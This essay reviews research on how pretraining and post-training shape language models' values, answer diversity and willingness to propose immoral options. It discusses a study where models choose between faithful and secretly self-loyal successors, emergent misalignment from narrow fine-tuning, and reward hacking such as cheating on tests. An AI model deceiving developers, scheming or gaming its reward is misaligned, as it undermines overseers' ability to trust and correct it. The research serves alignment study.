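Sivaprasad and colleagues measured value bias, the pull of a model's first answer from the average towards the ideal, in Llama models before and after post-training. They report that the pull grows with model size and with post-training. But their lowest score, 54%, was for the smallest Llama 2 base model, and their highest, 78%, was for the largest post-trained Llama 3 model. These models differ in size and generation as well as in training, so we can't tell from the gap how much post-training contributed.

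Even a fair comparison between two versions of one model has a problem. A base model continues text and may not treat a question as something to answer, so more of its numbers may be arbitrary. Suppose that a share e of a model's numbers are arbitrary and equally likely to fall on either side of the average, and that the rest fall on the ideal side with probability s. The measured share is then

(1 − e) × s + e × 0.5

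If s is 75%, a model that always answers properly scores 75%, while one that gives arbitrary numbers four-fifths of the time scores 55%. Post-training could therefore seem to create a value bias when it has only taught the model to answer questions. Greater size could also seem to create one, since larger models follow questions better.

In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad and colleagues don't settle on one source of a model's norms. They write in the introduction that a model learns them in pretraining or from the prompt, and in the glossary they add reinforcement learning from human ratings.

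GPT-4's ideals are only weak evidence that post-training is the source. In the first study, GPT-4 gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 of the 40 quantities, whereas people did so for only one. For example, people put the ideal percentage of high-school students who drink underage at 13.71, and GPT-4 put it at zero. A cautious company might well train a model to answer this way. But the human figure looks like an average, which would be above zero if even one participant gave a higher answer, so many participants may also have answered zero. GPT-4 was also tested only after post-training, so nobody can check whether its base model had the same ideals.

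### Less varied answers

Post-training also seems to make a model's answers less varied. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters. In most pairs, one version was trained to follow instructions, and the other was also trained on preferences, which are judgements by people or another model about which of two answers is better.

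In one task, the models named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". The researchers simulated 150 people per model, partly by giving the model different personal descriptions, and each simulated person answered twice. To measure how much individuals differed, the researchers calculated how much more people agreed with themselves than with each other. Real people scored 15.82. All the models scored far lower, and preference training lowered their scores by about another 0.5.

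In the second task, people and models judged which of two animals, or two politicians, was more similar to a third. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population has more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, this probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for models by about 8 percentage points on average.

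The study doesn't compare pretraining with post-training, although its conclusion mentions base models. Its only base model, a version of Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of both sets of results. They found that one kind of post-training reduces variety compared with another.

More recent work supports this distinction. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), training a model to imitate examples can make its answers either less varied or more varied than they should be, depending on the model and the data. Training on preferences has tended to reduce variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also identifies post-training as the source of a mismatch between the distributions models can describe and the answers they produce. A model with this flaw might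 correctly estimate that one traveller in a hundred would try something drastic, but give the same sensible suggestion in every one of a hundred conversations.

### How a taste for familiar text could remove crimes

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the loss of variety to the people who rate answers. Raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. In existing collections of ratings, the researchers found that raters tend to prefer the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct.

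A little algebra shows what this could do to the hijacking. In the ideal case, a common form of reinforcement learning changes the probability of an answer y to

P_after(y) ∝ P_before(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the answer's rating, and β determines how strongly training holds the model to its old probabilities. Suppose the rating is the answer's quality q(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, α × log P_before(y). Then

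P_after(y) ∝ P_before(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y) / β)

The exponent is greater than 1, so likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. The table uses invented probabilities and an exponent of 2, for a case in which raters consider all four suggestions equally good.

| Suggestion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Take a taxi | 60% | 73.4% |
| Call a friend | 36% | 26.4% |
| Flag down a delivery van | 2% | 0.08% |
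| Hijack a car | 2% | 0.08% |

If a researcher asked the question 100 times, the chance of getting at least one answer involving a hijacking would be 87% before this training and 8% after it. The model would seem to have learned to leave out crimes, even though the raters in this example don't object to crimes.

The delivery van reveals what happened, because it has become just as rare. If two options were equally likely before training, the bonus for familiarity affects them equally, and only the difference in quality can separate them afterwards:

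P_after(hijack) / P_after(van) = exp((q(hijack) − q(van)) / β)

If answers suggesting the van fell to about 1 in 1,200 and answers suggesting the hijacking fell to 1 in 120,000, the extra factor of 100 would come from the raters' low opinion of hijacking. It would also help to include selling the car for a lift, which is a terrible idea but not a crime. If that suggestion fell as far as the hijacking, the raters may have been penalising bad advice in general.

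Options that become rare in this way remain fairly easy to recover. Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model to list possible answers with their probabilities, instead of giving a single answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 6% of the possible answers with one response. With up to 100 responses, it covered 93% when asked for all the answers and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. If suggestions of hijacking behave like these answers, asking for a long list could bring them back even after post-training has almost eliminated them from single answers.

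Post-trained models also tend to write longer answers, which can include suggestions that a base model would give over several attempts. An answer that lists six ways to reach the airport may leave out fewer options than a base model's single suggestion, even if every run produces the same six. A comparison of the two should therefore count the different options in lists of equal length.

Post-training can pass on values that first came from pretraining text. Developers often replace human raters with a *reward model*, a program that predicts ratings, and they usually build it from a pretrained language model. Reward models built on Llama differ consistently in their values from those built on Google's Gemma, so they seem to inherit some of their preferences from pretraining.

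### Changing the text about AI

The second kind of comparison changes the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model was trained on roughly 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which came from longer, higher-quality documents.

The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. They replaced the flagged documents, about 9% of the total, with others from the same collection. The third and fourth models were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in difficult situations. These were written as news articles, research papers,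 film plots and science fiction. The AI behaved badly in the third model's invented documents and well in the fourth's.

Tice and colleagues then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

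| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The matching documents described situations like those in the questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents per question for each kind of behaviour. The fourth model's low rate in the first column could therefore be partly due to training on situations similar to the test questions. The second column is better evidence because the researchers wrote no documents for those questions, and the good documents still reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%.

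The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so 51% doesn't show that the model prefers bad actions. The extra documents also had no effect on questions they didn't match. Removing the ordinary text about AI had a larger effect, which suggests that this text makes models choose worse. But the filter removed factual and favourable discussion of AI as well as depictions of evil machines, so it's hard to tell which part of the text was responsible.

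The model trained on almost no text about AI still chose the good action most of the time. Perhaps it had learned from text about people that someone given a job should be honest and follow instructions. If so, part of a model's behaviour as an AI system comes from human norms in its pretraining text, as the inheritance claim requires.

### Learning to reject an option

The invented documents about good behaviour often describe an AI that considers a bad action and decides against it, and they explain why. The fourth model, which chose the bad action least often, was therefore trained on a great deal of text about such actions, including many cases like that of Ben, who thinks of hijacking a car and rejects the idea.

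The filtered model is closer to Ana. Tice and colleagues think it probably hadn't learned the considerations involved in deceiving its developers, because its training data contained so little about AI systems in such situations. The model chose the bad action in 31% of the matching questions, compared with 9% for the fourth model. So when someone offers a model a bad option, training on text about others rejecting such options may protect it better than training on no text about them.

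But the test supplied both actions, so it can't show how often either model would have come up with the bad one itself. The filtered model might do so less often because its training data described fewer schemes, and the fourth model more often because its data described so many. If both were true, filtering would be better at keeping a model from coming up with bad options, and examples of rejection would be better at getting it to reject them.

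The good documents show AI systems both taking good actions and rejecting bad ones, and the filtered model read few examples of either. A cleaner comparison would use two sets of documents in which the AI takes the same good actions. In one set, the AI would first consider and reject the bad alternative, and the other set would never mention it. If models trained on the first set chose better, the rejections would be responsible.

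### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training. They were trained to imitate 2.15 million conversations and to learn from 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, some of which concerned safety. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action in 34% of the matching questions, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about good behaviour. Pretraining therefore still made a large difference after post-training.

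The model trained on text about bad behaviour ended up making better choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This is plausible, since raters can only penalise answers that the model sometimes gives. However, when the researchers added the documents about bad behaviour only near the end of base-model training, they found increases in bad choices that persisted after post-training. The same text can apparently have opposite lasting effects depending on when it is used in training, which complicates any simple account of inheritance.

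Post-training also made the fourth model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the two stages. Their documents dealt with AI systems that deceive people or seek power, while the safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with users who ask for dangerous or offensive material. Training a model to refuse these requests does not necessarily teach it not to deceive users.

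These figures may not apply to the models that companies now sell, because the experiment used small models and left out reinforcement learning for task success, which might teach an agent to exploit a scoring program. The experiment also trained each version only once, so chance could explain part of any difference between versions. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects would survive more extensive post-training.

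The experiment also concerned text about AI, whereas the human tendency concerns what people think of when they have a problem. To test whether models inherit that tendency, researchers could instead add stories about stranded travellers to the pretraining data of two models. One model would get stories in which travellers commit crimes to catch their flights, and the other would get stories in which they take taxis and never think of a crime. The researchers would then ask both models to list ways to reach the airport, before and after identical post-training, preferably using problems that appear in none of the stories.

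This doesn't have to involve pretraining a large model from scratch. Tice and colleagues also took an existing base model and added their good documents during a final billion tokens of training, half of which were new documents. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout.

### Narrow training with broad effects

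Later training can also make harmful proposals more common. Tice and colleagues cite research by Betley and colleagues (2025) on *emergent misalignment*, in which training an otherwise well-behaved model on data that is unsafe in one narrow way makes it misbehave much more broadly. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found the effect in realistic post-training settings. So even if pretraining gave a model a strong tendency to omit immoral options, a fairly specific mistake in later training could weaken it.

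Rewarding success could do so more directly. Suppose cheating is the only way to pass a test, so it earns a rating of 1 and everything else earns 0. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, if β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(10), or about 22,000. If training followed the formula exactly, an agent that cheated in 1 of 1,000 attempts beforehand would cheat in about 96% of them afterwards. A process like this could explain o3's habit of searching for stored answers.

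However, the reward can reinforce cheating only if the agent tries it. An agent that cheats once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly cheat during 100,000 training attempts. If it cheats once in a million attempts, the chance that it will cheat during those 100,000 is only about 10%. The two stages of training are therefore hard to separate as causes. Pretraining affects which options come up often enough to earn a reward, and the reward then determines which of them become common.

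### Learned characters or new tendencies

Researchers disagree about how later training produces this change in behaviour. On one view, a base model has learned from text to imitate many characters, including honest assistants and scheming machines, and later training mostly selects among them. Tice and colleagues, who describe their work in similar terms, study the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when told to act as a particular persona. They credit essays by Alex Turner, Joe Carlsmith and the pseudonymous writers nostalgebraist and Janus with inspiring their interest.

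The rival view is that pretraining produces a capable but fairly neutral model, and later training gives it most of its values and habits. Tice and colleagues think much post-training research is based on this assumption.

The first view can be written like the earlier calculation about genres, with a character c in place of a genre:

P(immoral option | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(immoral option | c)

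It offers a natural explanation of emergent misalignment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model initially favours an honest assistant over a schemer by 1,000 to 1. It then trains on ten examples, each three times as likely to come from a schemer. If it updated like an ideal reasoner, the odds of the schemer would rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the model would now favour the schemer by 59 to 1. It would also adopt the schemer's other habits, so it might suggest hijacking a car although none of the examples mentioned cars. If training only created a new habit, one would expect that habit to spread mainly to similar tasks.

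The experiment with altered text also fits this view, since documents about how AI systems behave changed what models did when they were told they were AI systems. This view also fits the finding that base models can produce answers much like those of post-trained models when given a few examples and some hints about the content. In that case, post-training has made an existing kind of answer more common. Tice and colleagues also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining.

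o3's search for answers that weren't there is easier to explain as a new habit that training had rewarded. Few characters in books behave like this, though a determined defender of the first view could say that o3 was imitating a programmer who cheats. Almost any behaviour resembles some character in a large enough collection of text, so the view needs to make predictions that could fail.

Tice and colleagues tested one such prediction, about emergent misalignment. If narrow training causes it by making the model act like a scheming AI described in its training data, then adding many more stories about well-behaved AI systems to that data should offer some protection. They found that adding such documents did not reduce emergent misalignment.

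This counts against the idea of learned characters, but perhaps less than it seems. In the invented example, suppose the good documents had made the honest assistant 100 times as likely at the start, raising the odds in its favour to 100,000 to 1. Five more bad examples would cancel that advantage, because 3⁵ is 243. Narrow training usually involves far more than 15 examples, so a test at the end would find no protection. If models select among characters in this way, good documents should delay emergent misalignment rather than prevent it, and researchers could look for the delay by testing the model after every few examples.
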